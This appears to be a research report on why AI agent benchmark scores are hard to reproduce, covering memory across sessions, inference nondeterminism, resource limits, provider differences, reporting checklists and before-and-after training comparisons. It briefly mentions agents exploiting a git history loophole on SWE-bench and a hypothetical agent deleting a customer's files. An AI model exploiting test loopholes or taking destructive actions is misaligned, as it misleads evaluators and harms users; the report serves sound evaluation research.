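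The dilemma arises because memory is useful only if earlier tasks influence later ones, and that influence stops trials from being independent. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) calls the usual arrangement an "episodic contract", in which an agent finishes a task, resets and loses whatever it learned. This is convenient for testers and developers because they can ignore earlier tasks. An assistant that serves the same person for months does not work this way, since it carries what it learned into later tasks.

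Such an assistant also carries over more than its memory store. Ding and colleagues list open tasks, permissions, login credentials and commitments in other systems, such as a calendar reminder or a half-finished purchase. If a tester empties the memory store but leaves the calendar reminder, the next trial still starts with something from the last one.

### Tests made of linked sessions

Testers can resolve this dilemma by running a series of sessions that depend on each other. The agent keeps its memory throughout a series, and testers reset everything before the next series. Each series counts as one independent trial.

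*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MemoryArena, a benchmark built on this plan. In one kind of task, an agent buys a television in one session and in a later session has to choose a stand that fits it, which it can only do if it remembers the television's size. Other tasks involve planning a group trip, searching the web under a growing list of conditions, and proving a result from a research paper step by step. The memory starts empty for each task and persists through all of that task's sessions.

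Tests may share the same memory software, so testers have to keep each test's stored memories separate. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software agents that work over several sessions, creates a separate memory space for each combination of model, random seed, test condition, run and code project. Otherwise, an agent with one memory design could read what an agent with another design had written.

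Linked sessions reduce the number of independent results. MemoryArena has about 4,850 sessions, but they belong to only 701 tasks. Twenty of the tasks are in physics, so a 50% success rate there has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Adding more tasks is hard because a senior doctoral researcher needs eight to ten hours to write each one in mathematics or physics.

Success rates were low, but he and his colleagues ran most of the tests with a small GPT-5 model, and stronger models would probably do better. With its full history in the context, the model completed 16% of tasks on average across the five types. The best of the memory and search systems raised this to 20%, and several others lowered it. No system completed a single group trip task. Memory helped most with web search, where the full record could exceed 120,000 tokens and a simple keyword search of past sessions raised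 success from 6% to 28%.

Success also became less likely as a task went on. He and colleagues attribute this to "belief drift", in which the agent makes small errors about the current situation, such as what it has already bought, and these build up from session to session until they determine its later decisions.

Some of the low scores can be explained without drift, because one mistake is enough to fail a task. In the shopping tasks, which have six purchases each, the model with its full history made 58% of the purchases correctly but completed only 1% of the tasks. If each purchase independently had a 58% chance of being right, all six would be right only about 4% of the time. Later sessions may also be harder regardless of drift, because they have to satisfy more conditions. To isolate drift, a tester could give the agent a correct summary of the earlier sessions and see how much its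 later results improve.

### Old history and current state

*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 161 tasks, each with earlier sessions that people wrote by role-playing. The agent then has to handle a new request, such as an order or a reservation. Every agent can therefore start with the same history, and the tester can repeat a task without any influence from the agent's earlier attempts. But because the agent didn't write the history, the benchmark can't measure how an agent's own mistakes build up.

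Agents most often failed by skipping a tool call, usually a lookup. They seemed to assume that information from old sessions was still current. For instance, an agent might rely on a customer's membership details from an earlier conversation without checking whether they had changed.

The scoring may exaggerate this problem. To pass, an agent has to leave the database in the right state, give a satisfactory reply and call the expected tools in the expected order. An agent that skips a check therefore fails even if it happens to be right. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the tester didn't anticipate. Merin and colleagues argue in effect that a skipped check could cause real damage in another situation. That is a fair reason to record it, but a tester could report it separately from the task result.

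Results also varied between repeated attempts. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, passed at least one of three attempts on 78% of the tasks but all three on only 48%, so on 30% of the tasks it both passed and failed with the same history. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customer, which is also a language model and can phrase things differently each time.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, let the agent's mistakes persist. In their benchmark, PraxisMemBench, an agent serves one user through 25 sessions in applications for tasks such as travel, food and finance. Both its memory and the state of the applications carry over to the next session, and nobody corrects them in between. If the agent saves the wrong preference in session 3, it may still be acting on it in session 20.

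Many tasks require the agent to combine a fact about the user with a procedure, such as how this user likes to post an update. Qin and colleagues found that problems linking the two made up 59.8% of failures in early sessions and 72.9% in late ones. The larger share doesn't by itself show that agents failed more often, but it suggests that saving the right facts is not enough if the agent later loses track of which fact goes with which procedure.

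The benchmark also has an "oracle" condition, which presumably supplies the correct memory. Agents in this condition completed 84% of the tasks that involve operating applications, compared with 22% for Claude Code with its own memory and 21% for an agent with the long history in its context. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from memory rather than task difficulty.

Letting state drift makes the later sessions hard to compare. By session 20, two agents are working with different memories and application data, because each has altered its own. A gap between their scores may reflect how well they handle session 20 or a single mistake much earlier. A fair comparison has to use the whole series, and the test set has only 20 series, one for each user. If scores from the same user's sessions had a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error would be about one and a half times what it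 would be for 500 independent sessions.

A tester could instead restore the correct memory and application data before every session. All agents would then start session 20 from the same state, but the test would no longer show how well they maintain that state over time. Running the benchmark both ways would give a direct estimate of how much drift lowers performance at each session, but would roughly double the cost.

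## Whether the starting state can be specified and held fixed

Restoring the same memory and application data before every session is possible only if a tester can record a state and later bring it back. This involves four tasks. Specifying a state means describing it in enough detail for someone else to build it. Setting it means putting a particular trial into that state. Verifying it means checking, with evidence other than one's own instructions, that the trial began in that state. Reproducing it means doing all this again later, perhaps in another laboratory.

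A tester can specify a starting state that never takes effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, requested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B at three levels of reasoning effort through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies. One of those companies, Amazon Bedrock, didn't receive the setting correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. With OpenAI's encrypted reasoning, a tester can set that part of the context exactly but can't specify what it contains.

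### Own machines and company services

The model usually runs on a different computer from the one the agent works on. The hardware, software and workload of the model's computer can affect the output, so they also belong under e in S(w, c, m, e). The table compares a tester who runs everything with one who uses the model through a company's service.

| Part | Specify | Set | Verify | Reproduce later |
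|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, own machines | Yes, by checksum | Yes | Yes, by checksum | As long as someone keeps the file |
| Weights, service | By name and version only | By requesting that name | Indirectly at best | Until the company changes or retires the model |
| Context, own machines | Yes, as a list of tokens | Yes | Yes, from the server's log | Yes |
| Context, service | The tester's part only | The tester's part only | Only as far as the company discloses it | The tester's part only |
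| Memory, own machines | Yes, as a copy of the store | Yes | Yes, by comparing copies | Yes |
| Memory, service | Only what the product displays | Sometimes, by deleting it or opening a new account | Hardly | Doubtful |
| Environment, own machines | Mostly, as a saved container and a list of hardware | Mostly | Mostly | Until the hardware or outside websites change |
| Environment, service | The agent's machine only | The agent's machine only | The agent's machine only | The agent's machine only |

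A checksum is a short number computed from a whole file. If two testers compute the same checksum from their copies of a model's weights, they almost certainly have the same weights. Someone who uses the model through a company's service can't compute a checksum, and has only the model's name and whatever the company says about it.

Recording the context as tokens is safer than recording it as text, because the software that runs a chat model adds formatting markers around each message before the model reads it. Epoch AI lists outdated versions of this formatting among the reasons one model can score differently at different companies. With outdated formatting, the prompt in the tester's files would be correct, but the model would have read something different.

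The environment is hard to specify even on machines the evaluator controls, because nobody knows in advance which details matter. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of whether a coding agent would choose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the prompt named no provider. The agent chose Azure, but the test had run under a user account called "azureuser", which appeared in every file path the agent saw, so Microsoft couldn't tell whether the agent would usually choose Azure.

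Microsoft also ran the same prompts on Linux and Windows with four models. Several chose Microsoft's .NET platform on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux for the same task. Folder names such as "test" or "poc" (for "proof of concept") seemed to make agents skip security features, presumably because they suggest throwaway code. Microsoft gives no figures for these effects, so it is unclear how often they occur. For the file paths, Microsoft suggests an easy fix, which is to run the test from a folder with a neutral name such as /workspace/project.

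### Why identical input can give different output

A model's output can differ from one run to the next even when the tester has fixed everything a customer can fix and set the temperature to 0, which turns off the random choice of tokens.

Most of the numbers in a model are in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains the consequence with three-digit numbers. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but with three digits the computer has to store 1250. Since each addition rounds the result, the order of the additions matters. On an ordinary computer,

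(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change a 21-digit number and disappears in the rounding. In the second line, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab also added eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different answers, although the numbers should total zero.

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large grids of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time. It rejects the common explanation that a language model's output varies because the processor adds up results from its many cores in whatever order they finish.

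The order of the additions changes with the number of requests. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic divide the work according to the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two cores and a request that needs the sum of a, b, c and d. If it is the only request, each core adds one pair, and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each core handles whole requests, and the result is ((a + b) + c) + d.

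The server would therefore give the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again. But a customer doesn't control what other customers send, so from the customer's side the output varies with how busy the server is.

These differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Each new token becomes part of the context, so one different token can change the text that follows.

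### The cost of removing the variation

The direct fix is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, a property engineers call batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. The change also slowed the server. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

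Later reports of how much batch-invariant arithmetic slows a model vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant arithmetic reduced the number of tokens a server could produce by up to 74%. Their alternative processes each prompt alone and then fills every batch to a constant size with dummy entries, so that the fast standard arithmetic always divides the work in the same way. This produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant arithmetic.

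The slowdown can also affect customers who didn't ask for repeatable output. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), a server's total output fell by 56% when one of the 11 requests it was handling had to be deterministic. *EigenAI* (2026), by contrast, claims a deterministic system with only about 1.8% more delay. These figures come from different models, machines and measures of speed, so they can't be used to tell which method causes the least slowdown. A tester with a private server can probably accept a test that takes a third longer, but a company with millions of customers has much less reason to accept that delay.

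Software with a "deterministic" setting doesn't always deliver exact repetition. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define deterministic inference as follows. With the same model and configuration, any two requests that have the same prompt and the same starting state for random choices must get exactly the same numbers at every output position, down to the last bit. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another common program, by varying four things:

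- which other requests were in the batch
- how the server divided up a long prompt
- whether it read a piece of text as part of the prompt or generated it
- whether it reused stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text

Three of the four deterministic configurations passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some comparisons of every kind with Gemma 3 4B. A mismatch in the last bit rarely changes the chosen token, and Qin and colleagues say it isn't necessarily a bug. Still, a tester who needs exact repetition should check for mismatches on the model being tested.

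Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they proved mathematically that its scheduling and stored calculations don't affect the output. It generates text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than SGLang's. Even these systems are guaranteed to repeat their output only within one configuration. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the hardware, the arithmetic software, the number format or the way the model is split across processors. Someone who repeats a test in five years will probably have changed at least one of these.

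Exact repetition helps a tester trace a bug or check another person's result, but it doesn't make a score more accurate. Suppose an agent passes a task 30% of the time on an ordinary server, where small numerical variations can change the outcome from run to run. On a deterministic server with fixed random choices, it will either always pass or always fail, so a hundred runs will give the tester no more information than one. The tester also can't measure the effect of changing a word in the prompt by running each version once, because the new word may send the agent down a different path, and the result will depend partly on luck.

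### How much an agent's score varies

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the variation between repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software bugs. They tested three open-weight models with two harnesses at two temperatures, running each of the 12 combinations ten times for a total of 60,000 attempts. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

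That gap would tend to grow with more than ten runs, so the standard deviation, which was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, is a better figure to remember. If a developer runs each version once and reports that a new method raised the score from 31% to 33%, the difference could easily be chance.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation, and sometimes increased it. It only delayed the point at which two runs first differed. For DeepSWE-preview, the median point was the 5th token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at 0. In one case at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run assumed that the code was in a particular file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder and fixed the bug.

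Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the harnesses. A tester who chose that setting to get steadier results would not have gotten them.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs 9 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point. This calculation covers only the variation between runs on the same 500 tasks. If the claim is about repairing software in general, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of up to about 2 points, which repeating the runs does not reduce.

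Results on single tasks vary more between runs than total scores do. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 53% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so its results were inconsistent on more than a third of them. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in web applications, includes a task on which one model scored from 0 to 0.679 over three runs. The software had returned the applications to an identical state before each run, so changes left by earlier runs cannot explain the difference.

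### When the test machine runs out of memory

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line, didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of container faults, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Container software has separate settings for the amount it guarantees and the limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a trial, whereas the leaderboard's provider tolerated such spikes. The published specification was too incomplete to determine which setup was right.

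Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. It describes three of them in the most detail.

| Resource limit | Trials that failed from infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points, within the margin of chance |
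| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. They hardly raised the score, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on track to reach a correct solution.

Above that level, infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 more points, but the score rose by almost 4 points. Even if every trial saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. Anthropic found that agents used the extra memory for approaches that the tighter limits ruled out, such as installing large packages or running demanding tests.

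In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a full set of Python data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the necessary mathematics from scratch, which works under a tight or a loose limit. The two limits therefore create different tasks, both reasonable, because the loose one tests whether an agent can solve the problem at all and the tight one tests whether it can do so on a modest computer.

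Anthropic recommends that benchmarks publish both the guaranteed amount and the limit, and choose them so that scores at the two differ by no more than chance would explain. This rule needs a large enough sample. In a small test, chance could explain almost any difference in scores, so a tester could use the rule to justify a very generous limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten attempts at each, increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this figure. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations.

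### What an outside tester cannot see or keep

Several companies may offer the same open-weight model. When Epoch AI ran popular models at different companies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, scores differed between companies for every model. Some companies returned empty or incomplete answers, and some cut answers off at a lower length limit than they advertised. Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers, so its scores reflect both the model's quality and the service's reliability. The companies were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, a newer model, than the more established Qwen3. They tend to fix such bugs over time, but independent testers want results as soon as a model comes out.

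The interface can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the standard one most companies support. MiniMax has an interest in promoting its own interface, but a difference that large would be enough to reverse most comparisons between models.

Testers of a closed model have no second copy to compare it with. Microsoft warns that companies update models without notice and that coding agents often update themselves. An update to the agent can change its system prompt, and a customer who never sees the prompt can't tell what changed. A model has a version name, but testers may see a change to the harness only as a different score. Once a company retires a model, as OpenAI did with code-davinci-002, testers can't run another trial, even if they still have every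 transcript.

Testers can sometimes check which model a service is running. According to Epoch AI, they can detect whether a company has stored the weights at lower precision, and possibly whether it has made errors in setting up the model. But the tester needs a correctly installed copy of the model, knowledge of the company's software, and control over settings such as the random seed, which not every company offers. In practice, evaluators try to reproduce known scores through the service and hope that the company has set up the model correctly.

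Exact repetition would make this check much simpler. If a company ran a published model on deterministic software and disclosed its configuration, anyone with the same hardware could run the same prompt and check whether the outputs match bit for bit. On an ordinary server, rounding differences can also change the output, so the tester has to work out whether a mismatch comes from rounding or from a different model.

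With a closed model, a tester can only check for changes by periodically repeating a fixed set of tasks and comparing the scores. Results from Bjarnason and colleagues suggest how large a change this can detect. If one run of 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so only a change of more than 4 points would stand out clearly. A smaller change, or one that affects other kinds of task, would go unnoticed.

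### Whether an unfixed state makes a result meaningless

A sceptic could argue from this that many published scores have no clear meaning. A score is supposed to estimate S(w, c, m, e). If the tester can't say what w, c, m and e were, and nobody can restore them, it is unclear which quantity the score estimates, and nobody can check it.

But a score can also estimate an average over many states. The tester describes a range of conditions, draws a sample from it, and estimates

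S̄(w) = the average of S(w, c, m, e) over the stated distribution of c, m and e.

A tester who spreads the trials over two weeks and all hours of the day doesn't need to know the exact conditions of each trial, such as how busy the server was, just as a pollster doesn't need to know each person's mood on the day of the interview. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect. It recommends running tests at several times and on several days.

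How the tester distributes the trials affects the precision. Suppose that conditions on the server shift the true score from day to day with a standard deviation of σ. If the tester divides n trials equally between d days, then approximately

standard error = √(σ²/d + S(1 − S)/n)

With S = 0.5, σ = 2 points and 1,000 trials, the standard error is about 2.5 points if the tester runs all the trials on one day and 1.8 points if the tester spreads them over five days. Running more trials on a single day cannot reduce it below 2 points.

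Statisticians already treat benchmark questions this way. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger "question universe" and the average over that universe as the quantity of interest. Similar guidance from NIST, AI 800-3 (2026), uses a family of statistical models to estimate the uncertainty in the scores of 22 language models. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over the wider population they represent, and says the two need different calculations. Evaluators could sample and analyse days, servers and harnesses in much the same way.

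Comparisons between models are easier still, because shared conditions partly cancel out. Anthropic found that leading models' scores on individual questions usually have a correlation between 0.3 and 0.7. If two models' overall scores each have a standard error of 2 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.8 points when the scores are treated as independent. With a correlation of 0.5, pairing the results question by question reduces it to 2 points. Running both models during the same hours and on the same kind of machine should help for the same reason.

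So the sceptic's argument fails for claims about average performance. For several other kinds of claim, though, a sampled average isn't enough.

Sampling starting conditions provides little information about how a model performs under the best ones, which matter most for dangerous capabilities. If a tester samples 300 sets of conditions from a range and the model succeeds in none of them, up to about 1% of the conditions in that range could still lead to success. An attacker would search for those conditions and might also try ones outside the range.

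Averaging over c, m and e also assumes that w stays the same. If the company replaces the model halfway through the test, the average describes a mixture of two models, and the tester may not know it.

Running more trials doesn't remove bias from a comparison if each model is always tested under its own conditions. If two developers test their own models on machines with different memory limits and interfaces, each can measure its model's score very precisely, but the comparison will still be biased. An average also doesn't transfer to conditions outside the sample. Microsoft gives the example of a team whose developers are split between macOS and Windows but whose tests run on only one operating system.

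Finally, explaining a single event requires the actual state. To find out why an agent deleted a customer's files last Tuesday, an investigator needs the agent's context, memory and environment from that day. Averages over a thousand other trials can only help the investigator decide where to look.

### What a report must disclose

NIST's main guidance on running these tests is AI 800-2, a draft that was open for comment until 31 March 2026. In the first of its three stages, NIST asks evaluators to define clear objectives (Practice 1.1) and then choose benchmarks that meet them (Practice 1.2). This order is sensible because evaluators need to know what they want to claim before they can decide which conditions to fix and which they can sample. In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and asked NIST to make reliability an objective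 as well. Results from Bjarnason and colleagues support them, since two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in how often they solve the same task twice.

Agent tests need a more detailed specification than question-and-answer tests. The international network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), excludes agent tests because they raise further questions about reliability, harness design and sandbox configuration.

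In December 2025, NIST described how easily a basic test condition can go unreported. Its testing centre was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. Which setting was preferred wasn't clear in the benchmark's documentation, so the centre found out about the difference by reading the other evaluators' transcripts. It now runs coding tests fully offline. In cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install packages and visit an approved list of websites.

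The centre also found that some of its prompts didn't match the rules it meant to enforce. In CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, the prompt barred agents from looking up further details of the vulnerability online, but the centre considered it reasonable for them to download the software's source code. A model that followed the prompt strictly would have been at a disadvantage. The new prompt explicitly allows the download.

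The following list combines recommendations from NIST, Anthropic and Microsoft with conditions that changed scores in the experiments above.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The claim that the test should support, and whether it concerns these tasks or a wider population |
| Weights | The exact version or checksum, the number format, the company that served the model, and the dates of the test |
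| Context | The full prompts, rules and tool descriptions, and any text that the service is known to add |
| Memory | What the store contained at the start, what carried over between steps and trials, and how the tester reset it |
| Environment | The harness and its version, the operating system and installed tools, guaranteed and maximum resources, limits on time and tokens, internet access, temperature and reasoning effort |
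| Results | The number of runs, the spread between them, and how the tester counted crashes, refusals and empty answers |
| Unknowns | Anything the tester couldn't see or verify, such as hidden instructions or encrypted reasoning |

NIST also recommends sharing transcripts, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to list. After SWE-bench users discovered the git history loophole, they could use the published logs to work out how much it had affected the leaderboard. Publishing every transcript would expose private test questions, so NIST suggests releasing only those from a representative subset of the tasks.

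## What a change in score shows about training

Even a fully documented test describes a model only as it was when it was tested. Developers and researchers also use scores to support claims about the past, usually that a course of training gave a model a new skill. Their evidence is typically a low score before the training and a higher one after it.

### Records and ready states

In one account from the philosophy of physics, a record is a present state from which someone can infer a past event, given what they know about the state before that event. For example, a car's trip meter that reads 120 km shows a journey of 120 km only if it read zero at the start. If it read 90 km at the start, the journey was 30 km.

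David Albert argues in *Time and Chance* (2000) that all measuring devices work this way. Chen (2020), in *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws*, discusses the argument in terms of a device with a "ready" state and a "click" state. For a particle detector, it goes roughly like this:

1. The detector is now in its click state. That alone doesn't show that a particle has passed, because the detector could have been in that state all along.
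2. If it was in its ready state an hour ago, and only a particle can trigger it, a particle has passed within the hour.
3. Evidence that it was ready an hour ago, such as a line in a logbook, is itself a record. It depends on a still earlier ready state, in which the page was blank.
4. The same question arises about the blank page, and so on back in time.

Albert ends this regress at the beginning of the universe. His Past Hypothesis is that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's large-scale appearance.

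A main objection to the Past Hypothesis, which Chen attributes to John Earman, is that the entropy of the early universe isn't well defined, so the hypothesis is not even false. Gryb (2020), in *New Difficulties for the Past Hypothesis*, adds that any way of counting possible universes that stays the same over time counts some physically identical universes as different. He argues that the hypothesis would lose its explanatory power if the way of counting were allowed to change over time.

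These objections concern where the regress ends. They don't affect the first two steps, which don't depend on cosmology. *Records Theory* (2007) likewise observes that present correlations are hard to interpret for someone who can't confirm that they primed the measuring apparatus.

Albert and Chen write about physics, and this report applies their reasoning to model tests. The trained model's score corresponds to the detector's click, the training to the past event, and the ready state to how the model would have scored before the training from the same context, memory and environment. Testers have an advantage over physicists here, because they can keep a copy of the old weights and run the test on it today.

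### How likely the score was without the training

Probabilities make the role of the ready state more precise. For a given score,

odds that training added the skill, after seeing the score = odds before × P(score | training added it) / P(score | training did not)

Both probabilities must be conditioned on the same c, m and e. The score supports the claim only to the extent that it would have been less likely without the training.

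Suppose the old model's true success rate with a certain prompt is 60%, and a new model solves 66 of 100 independent tasks with the same prompt. A true rate of 66% fits the new result best, but the result is only about twice as likely at that rate as at 60%. Someone who started with even odds that training helped would therefore raise that probability to at most about 68%.

Now suppose the tester measured the old model with a worse prompt and got 35%. Comparing the two models' scores wouldn't isolate the effect of training, because the models started from different states. The new model's 66 successes in 100 trials would still be about 400 million times as likely at a true rate of 66% as at 35%. More trials with the new model would increase that ratio without correcting the mistake.

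### Two models and two prompts

The remedy is to test both models with both prompts. In this invented example, memory and environment stay the same throughout.

| | Prompt 1 (c₁) | Prompt 2 (c₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (w₀) | 35 | 60 |
| New model (w₁) | 62 | 66 |

A developer who changed the prompt along with the model would report a rise from 35 to 66, or 31 points. One way to divide it is to change the prompt first and then the model:

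[S(w₀, c₂, m, e) − S(w₀, c₁, m, e)] + [S(w₁, c₂, m, e) − S(w₀, c₂, m, e)] = 25 + 6

This attributes 25 points to the prompt and 6 to training. Changing the model first gives

[S(w₁, c₁, m, e) − S(w₀, c₁, m, e)] + [S(w₁, c₂, m, e) − S(w₁, c₁, m, e)] = 27 + 4

Now training accounts for 27 points and the prompt for 4. Both calculations are correct, and the four scores give no reason to prefer either order. The results differ because 21 of the 31 points could have come from either change alone. Of the other 10, 6 required the training and 4 required the better prompt. If the two effects were additive, the new model would have scored 87 with prompt 2.

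An analyst could average the gains from the two orders and credit training with 16.5 points, but this is a convention for sharing credit, and the gain isn't 16.5 points with either prompt. Which figure is useful depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer who will keep using prompt 1 gains 27 points from the new model, and one who already uses prompt 2 gains 6. Someone who wants to know what the model learned in training should give more weight to the 6-point gain, since the old model could already do most of the tasks with a suitable prompt. Even that gain might be smaller with a third prompt that suited the old model better.

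A crossed comparison also needs more data than a single score does. If each of the four scores comes from 100 independent tasks, the 21-point overlap has a standard error of almost 10 points.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) tested saved versions of OLMo 7B from different points in its training, each with an easier and a harder method. For analogies, the easier method had the model pick an answer from a list, and the harder one had it produce an answer. For word prediction, the easier method read the model's probabilities directly, and the harder one asked it a question about the next word. In both cases, the effect of training depended significantly on the method, and the easier method revealed the ability earlier. A claim about when a model learned to complete analogies therefore needs to name the method.

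### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Striking evidence about before-and-after scores comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training models on mathematics and code. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks each one, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with much worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

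The random reward went to each answer with 50% probability, regardless of its content. The format reward went to any answer with something in a box, as the prompt requested. For the incorrect reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the training questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer.

They also tried different prompts on the untrained model. One experiment forced every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Another put lorem ipsum placeholder text before each problem. The table combines these results, with the trained scores calculated from the gains Shao and colleagues report.

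| Training | Prompt | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Default | 49.4% |
| None | Response begins with the line about Python | 64.4% |
| None | Placeholder Latin | 68.8% |
| Format reward | Default | 63.2% |
| Random reward | Default | 70.8% |
| Incorrect reward | Default | 73.5% |
| Correct reward | Default | 78.5% |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they raised the score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The Latin text raised it by 19.4 points with no training. Shao and colleagues warn that randomly chosen text doesn't always help, so this prompt may have helped by chance. Still, training with the format reward raised the score no more than the line about Python did.

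How the model worked before training explains much of the result. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, even with the bad rewards. Llama and OLMo models, which didn't have this useful habit, mostly gained little from the bad rewards or got worse.

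Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by rewarding any answer that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps almost every answer contained code, and the score rose. When they withheld the reward from answers with code, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, so code can't be the whole explanation. Less repetition may also explain part of the gain, since the untrained model tended to repeat itself and rewarding it for not doing so helped too.

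### How a coin toss can train a model

It is less obvious why random rewards would push a model in any direction. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the same question, so random rewards and penalties should cancel out over time.

Shao and colleagues point to a safety limit in GRPO called clipping. In their set-up, rewards stop raising a token's probability once it is more than 20% above its earlier value, and penalties stop lowering it once it is more than 20% below. Updates that move the probability back toward its earlier value still apply. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit applies, so on average the token becomes more likely. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever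 the model already does often.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the random rewards no longer helped on average, though a few runs improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a far simpler problem, choosing between two equally good actions. GRPO moved towards whichever action was already more likely, while REINFORCE, a standard older algorithm, did not.

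Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty rewards, lists three competing explanations. The first is clipping. The second is that the model had memorised test items. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), for example, proposes that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. According to the third, the strength of the starting model matters more than clipping, because the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal and some models outside the Qwen family also gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over different tokens. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so their results are hard to reconcile.

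### Understated baselines

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the claims in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with other published scores for the same starting models. Most of the seven papers reported a much lower score for the starting model than its developer or a standardised evaluation had. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the starting model's properly measured score.

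Several ordinary faults could lower a baseline score, such as the wrong answer format, an unsuitable temperature or an output limit that is too low. A tester can correct all of these without changing the model's weights. If training mainly teaches a model to cope with a badly prepared test, the gain doesn't show that the model reasons better.

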